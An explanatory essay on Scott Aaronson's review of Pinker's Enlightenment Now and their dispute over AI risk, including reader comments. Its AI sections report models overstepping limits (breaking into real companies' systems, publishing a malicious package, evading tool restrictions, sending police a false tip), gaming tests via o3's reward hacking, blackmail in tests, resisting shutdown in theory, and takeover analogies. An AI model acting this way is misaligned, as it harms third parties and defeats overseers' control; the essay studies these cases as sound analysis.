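# Scott Aaronson's review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now and their dispute over AI risk

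## What did Aaronson accept in Pinker's book, and what did he reject?

Steven Pinker is a Harvard cognitive scientist who has written popular books on language, the mind and the long decline of violence, the last in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist, known mostly for his work on quantum computing, who writes the blog Shtetl-Optimized. In February 2018 Pinker published *Enlightenment Now*, a 500-page defence of reason, science and humanism, and Aaronson reviewed it on his blog on 22 March. Aaronson praises nearly everything in the book except its optimism and its treatment of the danger from advanced artificial intelligence. The two men discussed that danger again on the blog in 2022.

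In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, Aaronson recalls meeting Pinker while the book was being written and answering his questions about information, entropy, randomness and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data). The conversation may have affected a few paragraphs of the second chapter. Pinker thanks "Scott Aronson" in the preface, and Aaronson called the missing "a" the worst factual error he found. Six days after the review, Aaronson (2018) included Pinker's earlier *The Blank Slate* in *30 of my favorite books*, along with *The Beginning of Infinity* by the physicist David Deutsch, the source of Pinker's maxim that problems are solvable. So Aaronson raised his objections as an admirer who already shared most of Pinker's premises.

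### The case for progress

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) argues that people have successfully used knowledge to improve human life since the late 18th century. Life expectancy across the world rose from 30 years to 71. The share of humanity in extreme poverty fell from almost 90 percent to less than 10. Literacy rose from 12 percent early in the 19th century to 83 percent by the time of the book. Pinker plots about six dozen graphs of this kind and argues that the gains accumulate, rather than come and go in cycles, and that they help one another along. For example, a richer world can pay for cleaner air and more clinics, and a better-educated world starts fewer wars.

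Pinker then uses the same statistics to describe the problems that remain. Seven hundred million people still live in extreme poverty, almost a sixth of the world is illiterate, and nine countries together hold more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. Both descriptions are true, so Pinker insists that progress is not utopia.

Aaronson accepted all of Pinker's account of the gains, writing, "I agree with his facts, and with his interpretations of the facts." He thought that people show "colossal ingratitude" to those who brought the gains about, and offered himself as an example because he had heard of none of the six medical researchers and public-health reformers whom Pinker credits with saving more than 100 million lives each.

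Aaronson also agreed with most of Pinker's policy preferences and with the way of thinking behind them. On nuclear power, terrorism and genetically modified crops, both men think one should count how many people a course of action would help and how many it would harm, rather than rely on disgust, anger or vivid incidents. Aaronson did not go as far as full utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is whichever produces the most welfare overall, and he did not think anyone needs to worry about the total suffering of bacteria. He argued that people who already agree about what matters can still be wrong by orders of magnitude about what their values imply, and that they can discover this by counting.

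Several readers objected in the comments that the Enlightenment had also contributed to Nazism and communism. Whether it did depends on how the word is defined. In *Enlightenment Wars* (Quillette, 2019), a reply to critics, Pinker used it in what he called its conventional sense, to mean the ideal of using reason and science to advance human welfare. Aaronson had defended much the same usage a year earlier, arguing that if the Enlightenment includes every movement that borrows the prestige of science or exploits its inventions, then it includes Scientology and televangelism, and the word means nothing. That is a fair reply, but defining the Enlightenment by its good intentions leaves out what others do with its products, which a forecast has to include. Aaronson partly conceded this, and his pessimism starts from the same concern: he allowed that one could coherently blame the Enlightenment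 for putting "so many machine guns into the hands of toddlers".

### The dispute over optimism

Aaronson said he shared every aspect of Pinker's worldview except its optimism, which he described as central. He looked at the same situation and was "terrified rather than hopeful". He saw an excellent chance that the gains would come to nothing as civilisation slid back into authoritarianism and made its only planet harder to live on.

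To explain the fear, Aaronson imagined a book published in 1923 about how the condition of Europe's Jews had improved since their emancipation from legal restrictions. Its author admits that past results guarantee nothing, then lists what would have to go wrong for the gains to vanish. Antisemites would have to take over almost every country in Europe. They would have to be competent, and to want systematic extermination rather than the harassment that earlier persecutors had settled for. And the Jews would for some reason have to be unable to escape to Palestine or the United States. The author finds this combination absurdly unlikely and predicts more improvement with occasional setbacks, but within about two decades nearly all of it had happened.

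Aaronson leaves the reader to find the mistake, which is probably that the imaginary author treats the misfortunes as independent. In fact, a single regime brought about most of the other misfortunes through conquest and alliance. Smooth curves don't show this sort of dependence well. Prospect's *Steven Pinker's new book is a compelling manifesto for optimism* (2018), a mostly favourable review from a month earlier, contains a related complaint that graphs "smooth over a whole lot of contingency", also with Nazi Germany as the example.

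Aaronson's thought experiment about the 1923 book shows that a long run of improvement is compatible with a catastrophe just ahead, but it doesn't show how often that happens. He chose the example with hindsight, and one could as easily imagine confident books predicting doom that turned out wrong. Pinker has a real case of failed pessimism: experts predicted nuclear terrorism for forty years, and it has never happened.

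Some of Pinker's extrapolations easily hold up despite this. His bets that buildings will not become more flammable and that developing countries will not shut their schools are good ones, because those trends depend on a great many separate decisions, while a world war or a dictatorship can depend on very few. When pressed in the comments about Pinker's use of war statistics, Aaronson said that no known method could use the record of past wars to estimate the probability of a third world war, beyond showing that it is neither practically impossible nor practically certain. If that is right, Pinker overreaches, at least about catastrophes, when he says that the hopeful view has "the cold, hard facts on its side". But Aaronson's "excellent chance" of ruin has no better statistical support, as he more or less admitted by calling himself a worrywart by temperament.

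They read the politics of 2018 in the same two ways. Pinker spends several pages on the damage Donald Trump could do, then points out that support for Trump, for Brexit and for Europe's populist parties drops steeply among younger voters. Since people tend to keep their political values as they age, populism may die out with its supporters. Aaronson replied that one could also have called Nazism the last stand of people who sensed that history was against them. It lost, and the harm it did on the way out was enough to vindicate the shrillest pessimist of the 1930s. (Trump's return to the presidency in 2025 is evidence against a quick fade, though it hardly bears on the slow generational one Pinker had in mind.)

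Aaronson's second objection was to justifying optimism by its effects. Pinker warns that people who hear that climate change may end civilisation will become fatalistic, and that it is better to talk about solutions. Aaronson accepted that this attitude is useful but doubted that usefulness is a reason to believe something. A placebo may work on people who trust it, but it is hard to see how anyone could come to trust a pill they know to be a placebo. A writer in Scientific American defended Pinker's optimism by arguing that refusing to acknowledge progress breeds despair and discourages activism. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Aaronson's objection, because it also concerns the effects of the belief. Aaronson applied the same standard when a reader worried that Pinker's good news would make comfortable people complacent, answering that it is always dangerous to argue from consequences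 instead of truth.

Aaronson makes the problem harder with a thought experiment about a prison whose inmates could escape if they all believed they would succeed and worked together. Any inmate who sees that the others don't believe they will succeed can correctly conclude that he will probably die in prison.

Aaronson gives no numbers, but the structure is familiar from game theory, and a little algebra shows how easily it keeps inmates from acting. If an escape works only when everybody joins, an inmate gains *b* from a successful attempt and loses *c* from a failed one. If *p* is the chance that all the others join, then joining is worthwhile only when *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss equals the gain, *p* must exceed one half. With twenty other inmates, each independently 95 percent likely to join, the chance that all of them join is 0.95 to the twentieth power,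 about 36 percent. That is below one half, so a sensible inmate stays put even though nearly everyone is willing. Cheering him up doesn't change the odds, and he needs a reason to think that the others will join.

### Conditional optimism and the climate

Pinker has a better answer to this than the slogan that problems are solvable. The fullest version is in the Breakthrough Institute's *Enlightenment Environmentalism*, which he adapted from the book. He borrows a distinction from the economist Paul Romer. Complacent optimism is the feeling of a child waiting for presents on Christmas morning, whereas conditional optimism is the feeling of a child who wants a treehouse and realises that he can build one if he gets some wood and nails and persuades some friends to help. The second child's plan includes persuading others, so he sets about solving a milder form of the prisoner's problem, but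 the prisoner takes the others' gloom as fixed.

Pinker takes climate change seriously. He expects continued emissions to warm the world by at least 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level by 2100, and perhaps by 4°C or more. To stay within 2°C, the world would have to cut its emissions by half or more by mid-century and eliminate them before 2100, yet fossil fuels supply 86 percent of its energy. He wants carbon pricing, nuclear power, carbon capture, new technology and possibly geoengineering, and Aaronson would recommend all of these.

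Aaronson quotes Pinker's statement that we can solve such problems if we sustain the benevolent forces of modernity, but he omits the end of the sentence, where Pinker lists those forces as prosperity, wisely regulated markets, international governance, and investment in science and technology. Pinker says what would follow if these conditions held, and a person can fully accept that claim while still expecting the worst. Aaronson asks how likely the conditions are to hold. In his view, the work should have begun more than 40 years earlier, and a political movement that by then controlled the world's largest economy had grown more vitriolic in its denial as the evidence improved.

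There is evidence on both sides of the second question. In the Breakthrough Institute essay, Pinker cites two cases in which countries overcame the prisoner's dilemma: the 1963 treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests and the 1987 ban on chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which 197 countries ratified. The carbon dioxide that the world emits per dollar of output had also been falling for half a century. But total emissions had at best levelled off, at around 36 billion tons a year, and Pinker saw no sign of the steep fall that safety would require. *Review of Enlightenment Now*, an academic notice of the book, argues, probably rightly, that Pinker does not explain well enough how supplying a global public good differs from curbing pollution inside one country. A national government can compel its own polluters, but no one can compel national governments to cooperate.

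Aaronson attacked Pinker's optimism, but Pinker was uneasy with that label. His chapter on the future of progress ends by saying that "optimism" is "not quite right", since believing that things will always get better is no more rational than believing that they will always get worse. He prefers the Swedish statistician Hans Rosling's phrase, "a very serious possibilist". In an interview, *How We Evaluate Our Current Circumstances*, he says that what looks like optimism comes from a realistic view of how bad human life is by default. A possibilist makes no forecast, so Aaronson would have little to dispute with one. But Pinker also writes that he thinks humanity will deal with climate change, "for what it's worth". Aaronson's objection applies to this prediction, because the conditional argument around it does not support it.

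### Where AI stood among the dangers of 2018

The longer argument began with the part of the review about existential risk from AI, a danger that Pinker did not think was real. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can solve problems across many domains at about the human level or above. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds at most intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The fear is that if someone builds AGI, it or its successors become superintelligent, and alignment fails, people may face a machine that pursues the wrong goal and is too clever for them to stop.

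By 2018 Aaronson had spent years around communities where many people considered alignment the most pressing problem facing humanity. He strongly disagreed, because he thought "other, more prosaic things are much more imminent threats". He proposed a Yiddish-style proverb that we should only live so long as to see the AI-bots become our worst problem. The more prosaic threats, which fill the rest of the review, were climate change, the slide into authoritarianism, and nuclear war.

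Aaronson used numbers to assess the risk of nuclear war, as he and Pinker both recommend. He wrote that even a 0.5 percent chance per year is catastrophically too high over decades. Over the 72 years that Pinker counts without the use of a nuclear weapon in war, that chance compounds to about 30 percent. A world with that risk would still have about a seven in ten chance of getting through those years unharmed, so the peaceful record cannot rule it out. Pinker stresses that stockpiles have shrunk by 85 percent. Aaronson accepted this but worried about who now controlled the remaining weapons.

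Pinker calls nuclear weapons and climate change the world's two most pressing problems, and in 2018 Aaronson's list of urgent dangers looked much more like Pinker's than like that of the people who worked on AI risk. But they disagreed about whether AI belonged on the list at all. Pinker dismissed the fear of AI, likening it to the panic over the Y2K computer bug and attributing it to mistakes about the nature of intelligence, so his reasons for leaving AI out had little to do with timing. Aaronson thought AI could be a threat but ranked it low because he expected other disasters to arrive first. AI could therefore move up his list if it came sooner than he expected.

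## Do Pinker's four arguments against AI risk survive Aaronson's replies?

Pinker regards the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of false alarms about technology, and compares it with the panic over the Y2K bug. He tells the Y2K story at length in a Globe and Mail essay adapted from the book. Early programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits. In the 1990s computer scientists warned that on 1 January 2000 many programs would read the year as 1900 and fail, with lifts stopping between floors and nuclear plants melting down. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker was in New Zealand, the first country to reach the new year, and nothing happened. Many countries and small businesses that made no repairs had no trouble either, so he doubts that the repairs averted a disaster.

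The Y2K comparison is weak evidence by itself. The unprepared countries showed that Y2K was a false alarm, but no such test is possible for the end of civilisation. Pinker grants that some warnings are true. He also complains that scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities" distract people from climate change and nuclear war, but an unknown probability may be a large one. Aaronson wrote in the comments under his review that Pinker seemed to have started from the Y2K comparison and then looked for principles to support it. Even if he did, the principles could still be right. Pinker's four principles are that the idea of general intelligence is barely coherent; that clever creatures want to dominate only because of how they evolved; that the physical world would limit any machine; and that a clever machine would understand what people meant by their commands.

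### Newton and the chicken

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, another adaptation from the book, Pinker describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each of which holds or acquires the knowledge needed for certain goals in a certain domain. People can find food, win friends and bring up children, while a computer may recognise faces or simulate the climate. Since these problems call for different knowledge, Pinker thinks it makes no sense to ask when a machine will exceed human-level intelligence.

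Aaronson agrees that minds contain many special-purpose modules, such as a cat's hunting instincts. But he thinks there is just as clearly a general ability to solve problems. Newton had more of it than an ordinary person, who has more of it than a chicken. Newton was probably not near the physical limit, since his brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food that early humans could find. Given what Newton achieved with that brain, Aaronson doesn't see removing such constraints as a narrow technical matter, like building a faster calculator.

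Pinker's best answer comes from an interview that a forum user, C C, reposted as *Steven Pinker Interview + Could robots be counselors?* He calls general AI "a sloppy extrapolation of individual differences among human beings". People's brains share one design, so ranking people doesn't prove that the scale continues beyond them. The chicken comparison weakens this answer somewhat, because a chicken isn't human.

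Aaronson leaves open whether general ability is a single number or a vector, meaning a list of scores for different kinds of problem, but his argument needs only the list. If each of two minds beats the other at something, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent, and Pinker is right about such cases. But a machine that outscored everyone at programming, persuasion, planning and engineering would be formidable even if it were hopeless at charming mates, and we could tell without combining its scores into one number. Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal", which mentions no particular domain.

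In 2018, existing AI systems also supported Pinker's argument. He called each of them "an idiot savant" and gave the example of a program that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. That description no longer fits the best systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to register an email address. The model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, found a free email provider instead, opened an account and published a malicious software package. People who worry about general intelligence mean a range of skills this broad, even if one can still call it a bundle of skills.

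### The wish to dominate

Pinker made his second argument before the book, in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argued that human reasoning comes bundled with a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive, but a designed machine need not have that desire. It could resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

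Aaronson replies that this separation of intelligence from goals undermines Pinker's other reassurances. If intelligence is a set of tools that any motive can direct, then vast intelligence could serve goals that look insane to people. Humans have often put great intelligence to base or bizarre uses, so Aaronson sees no reason to assume a brilliant machine would be too sensible to turn the world into paper clips.

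Aaronson is right that separating intelligence from goals removes any reason to expect kindness as well as the reason to expect malice. But Pinker can answer the charge of inconsistency by saying that engineers choose the goal, and that they could choose the goal of doing what users mean. A machine with that goal would use its intelligence to work out what its users want. This is a good answer, but it depends on whether engineers can reliably give a machine the goal they intend, which is the alignment problem Pinker had hoped to dismiss.

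A machine with no desire for power could also come into conflict with people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the theory behind this claim. It distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, which help it achieve almost any final goal. Aaronson doesn't use the theory in his review, but Pinker had heard it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) recalls explaining it at an event shortly before the book came out, minutes before Pinker raised an objection that it answers.

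Suppose a machine assigns a value *V* to finishing its task, which could be anything, including making paper clips, and there is a chance *q* that someone will switch it off first. If the machine loses *c* by disabling the switch, it gains overall whenever *qV* > *c*. Pinker could answer that engineers design technology to satisfy several conditions at once. If the machine also assigns a penalty *d* to defying people, it will leave the switch alone as long as *qV* < *c* + *d*, so a large enough *d* makes it safe. But the machine's own goals have to include *d*, and knowing that people want them to include it isn't enough.

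Programmers also don't write a modern model's motives line by line. They train it on an enormous amount of human text and then adjust its behaviour, so the model can pick up human motives that nobody chose. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude resorted to blackmail in earlier tests with invented scenarios, and that Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says newer models no longer do this, which is the kind of correction Pinker expects from engineers. But on its Alignment Science Blog, the company has since described test scenarios in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model.

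Evidence from outside such scenarios supports Pinker more. The test with Mythos 5 was one of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems while trying to complete an exercise. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents of a goal beyond the assigned task or of an attempt to evade oversight. On this evidence, Pinker was right to doubt that intelligence brings a will to power, though the models still broke into the companies' systems.

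### Knowing what a command means

The other scenario Pinker mocks is a machine that obeys too literally. It might flood a town because someone asked it to maintain the water level behind a dam, or put everyone on dopamine drips because someone asked it to make people happy. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they need designers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also need a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. Pinker thinks intelligence includes working out what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals. In ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system blindly pursuing one goal would be "artificially stupid".

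This has held up well as a forecast about understanding, since current models usually interpret ordinary requests as a sensible person would. But a machine can interpret a request correctly without having the goal of fulfilling it, and calling such a machine stupid doesn't make it less capable.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) has the clearest evidence of this gap. METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip. The model instead wrote code that returned the correct answer already stored in the scoring program and stopped that program from measuring the real running time. When METR then asked ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, the model answered "no" every time.

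METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat on another task, with twenty runs for each wording. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, reprints the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Share of runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to approaches the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
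| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that the code will help research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With twenty runs, a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance, so none of the requests clearly helped. METR's explanation is that training rewards high scores, and cheating is an effective way to get them. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated this way.

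Pinker has a reasonable defence here. Across METR's broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs. It described its tricks openly, and METR thought the behaviour fairly harmless. The model may also have treated an artificial test as a game in which tricks were allowed. But o3 is now an old model, and MIRI counts many cases from 2026 in which the cheating looks deliberate and premeditated, so better understanding has not eliminated the problem.

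Anthropic's four break-ins show that knowledge can matter a lot or very little. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because someone had set up the tests wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Pinker would predict this of an intelligent machine that had misunderstood its situation.

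Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic strengthened that evidence and reran the test, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but attacked about as often. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model tended to interpret the facts in ways that let it continue. Such a model has no trouble understanding language, but its goals affect its conclusions.

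Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, lists less dramatic cases, in which models got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. It also describes a failure much closer to Pinker's literal-minded robot. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and the model sent a police department a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions had banned logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Any sensible person would have known not to send a false tip anyway. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the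 real-world impact of all these cases minimal.

### Mammoths and microchips

Pinker's argument from physical limits holds up better. He borrows it from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that instantly designs a faster chip to run on. The AI still has to make the chip, in factories that need a great deal of energy, materials from all over the world and carefully controlled air. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker adds that the physical world also slows learning, because a mind has to test its explanations against reality, and that takes time. He thinks that without human cooperation an AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat".

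A simple calculation supports him. If each round of self-improvement takes a year of design and two years of building, a machine that designs a thousand times faster cuts the round from three years to slightly more than two. Even faster design can't cut the round below two years. The limit is weaker for software, though, because a machine that improves its own code doesn't need a new factory each time.

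Aaronson replies by imagining a mammoth that reasons that early humans may be smarter, but mammoths are bigger and stronger, cheetahs are faster, and intelligence is only one factor among many. The mammoth would have been right for a long time, because intelligence doesn't produce spears overnight. Aaronson estimates that the human takeover took between 10,000 and a million years, depending on when one starts counting. But it was still a catastrophe for wild animals, and he compares it to the Chicxulub asteroid.

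So physical limits can merely delay a takeover, but one example doesn't prove that they always do. Apes, dolphins and crows are smarter than most of the animals around them, yet they haven't taken over. Individual intelligence also may not be what made humans different. Human brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone farmed or built a city, so much of the later growth in human power must have come from techniques that people accumulated and passed on. A person who had grown up alone, without tools or teaching, would have had little chance of killing a mammoth, and Newton, too, started from the work of Kepler and Galileo.

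This helps Pinker, whose 2019 essay describes ideas, norms and institutions as a technology spread across many brains. If he is right, a single brilliant machine facing humanity is more like a lone human facing the herd than like the whole human species. But a language model learns from much of what people have written down, and its makers can run many copies of it. Culture therefore weakens Aaronson's inference from Newton's brain, but it doesn't give people a permanent advantage over machines.

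Pinker has a stronger objection to the mammoth analogy. Early humans didn't need mammoths to make their spears, but an AI needs people to supply its chips and electricity. People can also see the danger coming, discuss it, and perhaps shut the AI down, as Dave does in the film *2001* when he disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. A delay would be very valuable if people could use the time.

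People might not refuse to cooperate. They already build data centres for AI because they expect to profit, and a refusal would work only if a great many of them joined in, which is the difficulty that Aaronson's prisoners had. People can also help without knowing it. Mythos 5 could not pay for a phone number, so it did face physical and commercial obstacles, as Naam would expect. But 15 systems installed its malicious package, and one of them leaked credentials that let the model into a security company's database.

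### Nuclear weapons and copyable code

Pinker's advice about a computer that is malevolent, tamper-proof and always on is "Don't build one." Aaronson answers that humans did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. He thinks a dangerous AI would be much harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because it would consist of code that anyone could copy, and one would be enough. Someone might propose building a good AI to neutralise the bad ones, but Aaronson sees little difference between that person and the people who worry about AI risk.

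In his 2019 essay, Pinker gives a fuller answer than "Don't build one". Rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules and the machines. He complains that people who predict disaster from AI write as if this had never happened. The complaint is fair about most technology, but this method works by learning from accidents that people survive, so it gives much less protection against a first accident that humanity does not survive.

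The AI accidents so far have been survivable. After the break-ins, Anthropic added monitoring and new tests, and built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. This is the kind of progress Pinker describes, though 30 percent is still a lot. The rest of the episode fits his argument less well. The company's checks before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, and the break-ins happened during testing, the precaution he relies on. He thought only idiots would give an untested machine control of the universe. An internet connection is much less than that, but a faulty setup provided one by accident.

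Events have strengthened Aaronson's point about copying. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can try to track. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and several companies now publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download. The companies can't take back a downloaded copy, and whoever has one can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, but renting them is far easier than enriching uranium.

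His claim that it would only take one is less convincing. If anyone can download a dangerous model, defenders can too, and a single bad copy will face many others of equal ability. One would be enough only if it were far ahead of the rest, or if attack were much easier than defence, as it is with nuclear missiles.

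## What did readers add about AI in the comments?

In his review, Aaronson invited people who had spent more time on AI than he had to examine Pinker's arguments about it in detail in the comments. Only 21 of the 215 responses discuss AI, and six more mention it in passing. Most of the rest argue about the Enlightenment's share of the blame for Nazism and communism, about inequality, about Islam, and, towards the end, about whether Immanuel Kant prepared the way for Auschwitz. Five are automatic notices that other sites had linked to the review. Pinker did not comment, but a year later he answered the thread's main charge in Quillette, where he traced racial nationalism to writers who rebelled against the Enlightenment. Aaronson had already told his readers much the same about the Nazis.

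### One bad chapter

The harshest comment on AI came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. He called Pinker's reasoning "horrifically bad" and complained that Pinker seemed not to know the standard book on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He said he was now disinclined to believe Pinker on subjects that he, Yudkowsky, didn't know. He wanted to avoid what the novelist Michael Crichton called Gell-Mann amnesia, in which a reader notices that a newspaper has botched a story about the reader's own field but still trusts the rest of the paper. Yudkowsky shared Pinker's humanism but didn't think that excused a bad argument. He would have to check every claim in the book, and that was too much work when he already agreed with its cause.

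Aaronson also suspected that Pinker had worked backwards from his conclusion, and faulted him for not answering the obvious replies himself. But he wrote that his bookshelf would be empty if he banned every author he had caught doing this. He had learned too much from Pinker to "throw out the whole meal over one piece of gristle", though he understood why it bothered Yudkowsky more than it bothered him.

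How much a bad chapter should count against the rest of a book depends on why it is bad. Suppose a reader starts out 90 percent sure that Pinker is a careful author, and thinks that careless authors botch a given subject 80 percent of the time and careful ones 10 percent. After reading the AI passage, the reader should raise the chance that Pinker is careless from 10 percent to 47 percent. So Yudkowsky's reaction isn't silly, especially since he judged the book on the subject he knew rather than searching for its weakest pages. But if even a careful author in Pinker's position would botch AI half the time, the chance that Pinker is careless rises to only 15 percent.

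Another reader, Edan Maor, gave a reason to think AI was that sort of subject. People who defend science usually hear "this technology will kill us" from opponents of science, so they dismiss it without reading the work of people who study the problem. If that is what went wrong, the chapter should make readers warier of Pinker's other answers to people who predict catastrophe, but not much warier of his literacy graphs, which come from datasets anyone can check. Joshua Zelinsky saw a similar unevenness in Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He found the evidence that violence had declined more convincing than Pinker's explanations, and thought Pinker had neglected nutrition and parasites as causes of rising IQ scores, a topic close to Pinker's own field.

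Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that became MIRI, went further than Yudkowsky. He thought Pinker's work opposed the values Pinker sincerely holds, and that readers would struggle to see this except in subjects they knew well. His only example was AI, so he gave other readers nothing new to check.

A reader called jonathan saw the AI excerpt on Twitter and became more sceptical of Pinker's writing in general. He also became more worried about AI, because even first-rate thinkers seemed to have such poor arguments against worrying. The lack of good arguments is weak evidence of danger at best. People who consider a danger imaginary have little reason to spend years studying it, so good arguments against worrying may be scarce because few people work them out.

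### Extinction and timing

Aaronson had ranked AI below other dangers because he expected the others sooner. One reader answered with two scenarios. In the first, a nuclear war kills 80 percent of humanity, large areas become uninhabitable, and the survivors, mostly rural, lose much of their technology. In the second, all life on Earth dies out or can never evolve further, and no intelligent species ever again lives within a thousand light years. The reader concluded that anyone who thinks the second is worse should worry about AI. Aaronson didn't reply.

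Derek Parfit makes a version of this comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argues that the difference between a war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everybody is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. How much worse extinction is depends on whether future people count. If only people now alive count, extinction is 1.25 times as bad as a war that kills 80 percent of them, so AI should come first only if it is at least four-fifths as likely to kill everyone as such a war is to happen. If future people count too, a thousand times as many people as are now alive would otherwise be born, and the survivors of a war would eventually recover, then extinction is about 1,250 times as bad. In that case AI should come first even if it is a thousand times less likely to kill everyone than the war is to happen.

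The order in which the dangers arrive does little to support Aaronson's ranking. A later danger matters less if an earlier one may strike first, but even at the rate Aaronson used for nuclear war, the world would probably get through seven decades without a nuclear war, and AI's weight would fall by less than a third. He could more plausibly have said that people can work on a later danger later, when they know what the machines are like. The reader also gave no probability for the second scenario, and an AI would have to be very thorough to kill the microbes too.

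Alex Mennen noticed that Aaronson and Yudkowsky seemed to agree on roughly everything about AI risk except how soon advanced AI would come, and asked whether they had debated that. Aaronson replied that they had discussed such things when Yudkowsky visited him at MIT four or five years earlier, but he recalled no published exchange. He didn't know how much he could explain about where their "differing priors", or starting beliefs, came from.

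If Mennen was right, Aaronson's view was closer to Yudkowsky's than his review suggests, and he ranked AI risk low because of a hunch about timing that he couldn't fully explain. That would be awkward, because Aaronson wanted people to rely more on numbers and less on intuition.

### What sort of machine?

FeepingCreature connected AI with the thread's main subject by treating the German bureaucracy as a general reasoning system and Hitler as its goal. In this analogy, the system interpreted the population's antisemitism as an instruction to kill every Jew in Europe, and carried it out efficiently and with little resistance. FeepingCreature asked why anyone should trust a more autonomous tool that people understand less, if their own tools of government can go so wrong.

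The example of Hitler's officials is a good reply to Pinker's claim that an intelligent system would work out what people meant, because they understood what he meant. It is a weaker example of a machine that misreads its instructions. Hitler wanted the murders and the bureaucracy carried them out, so it better illustrates a powerful tool in the wrong hands. Hitler also needed many people to cooperate, and some of them could have refused, whereas a ruler with obedient machines would need fewer people.

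A reader called noxsl doubted that the machine learning of 2018 could lead to the superintelligence Bostrom described. MIRI had illustrated the danger with *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the chance that a cauldron is full would keep adding buckets, because another one might raise the chance from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. But noxsl pointed out that an image classifier labels something a bird once the probability passes some threshold, say 90 percent, and then stops.

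noxsl made a partial exception for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. That exception has become important, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train their leading models. The cheating that METR found in o3 is one result. Still, o3 took a short cut and stopped, which isn't much like the broom. noxsl also expected that technical safety methods would have to wait for technical breakthroughs in AI itself. This was partly right, since much of today's safety work consists of testing kinds of model that nobody had in 2018.

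Joshua Cook thought nobody knew enough to say which human traits an artificial mind would share. Some traits that look like accidents of human evolution had turned out to help machines learn. Networks trained faster when researchers made them seek novelty, which resembles curiosity. Learning systems also often did better if they favored quick rewards at first and gradually gave delayed rewards more weight. Programmers control this with a discount factor, a number that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value, while at 0.99 it keeps about 90 percent. Cook wondered whether even humans' small working memory might be necessary for abstract thought.

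Alex L objected that the mathematician John von Neumann could recite the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* for ten minutes or more. That shows remarkable long-term memory, but working memory is what a person can hold in mind at one moment, so Cook's guess still stands. It also complicates Pinker's argument that a machine would lack the drives that natural selection gave people. If a drive helps almost any learner, engineers may build it in, or training may produce it, without natural selection. However, curiosity is very different from a desire to dominate, and Cook drew no confident conclusion for either side.

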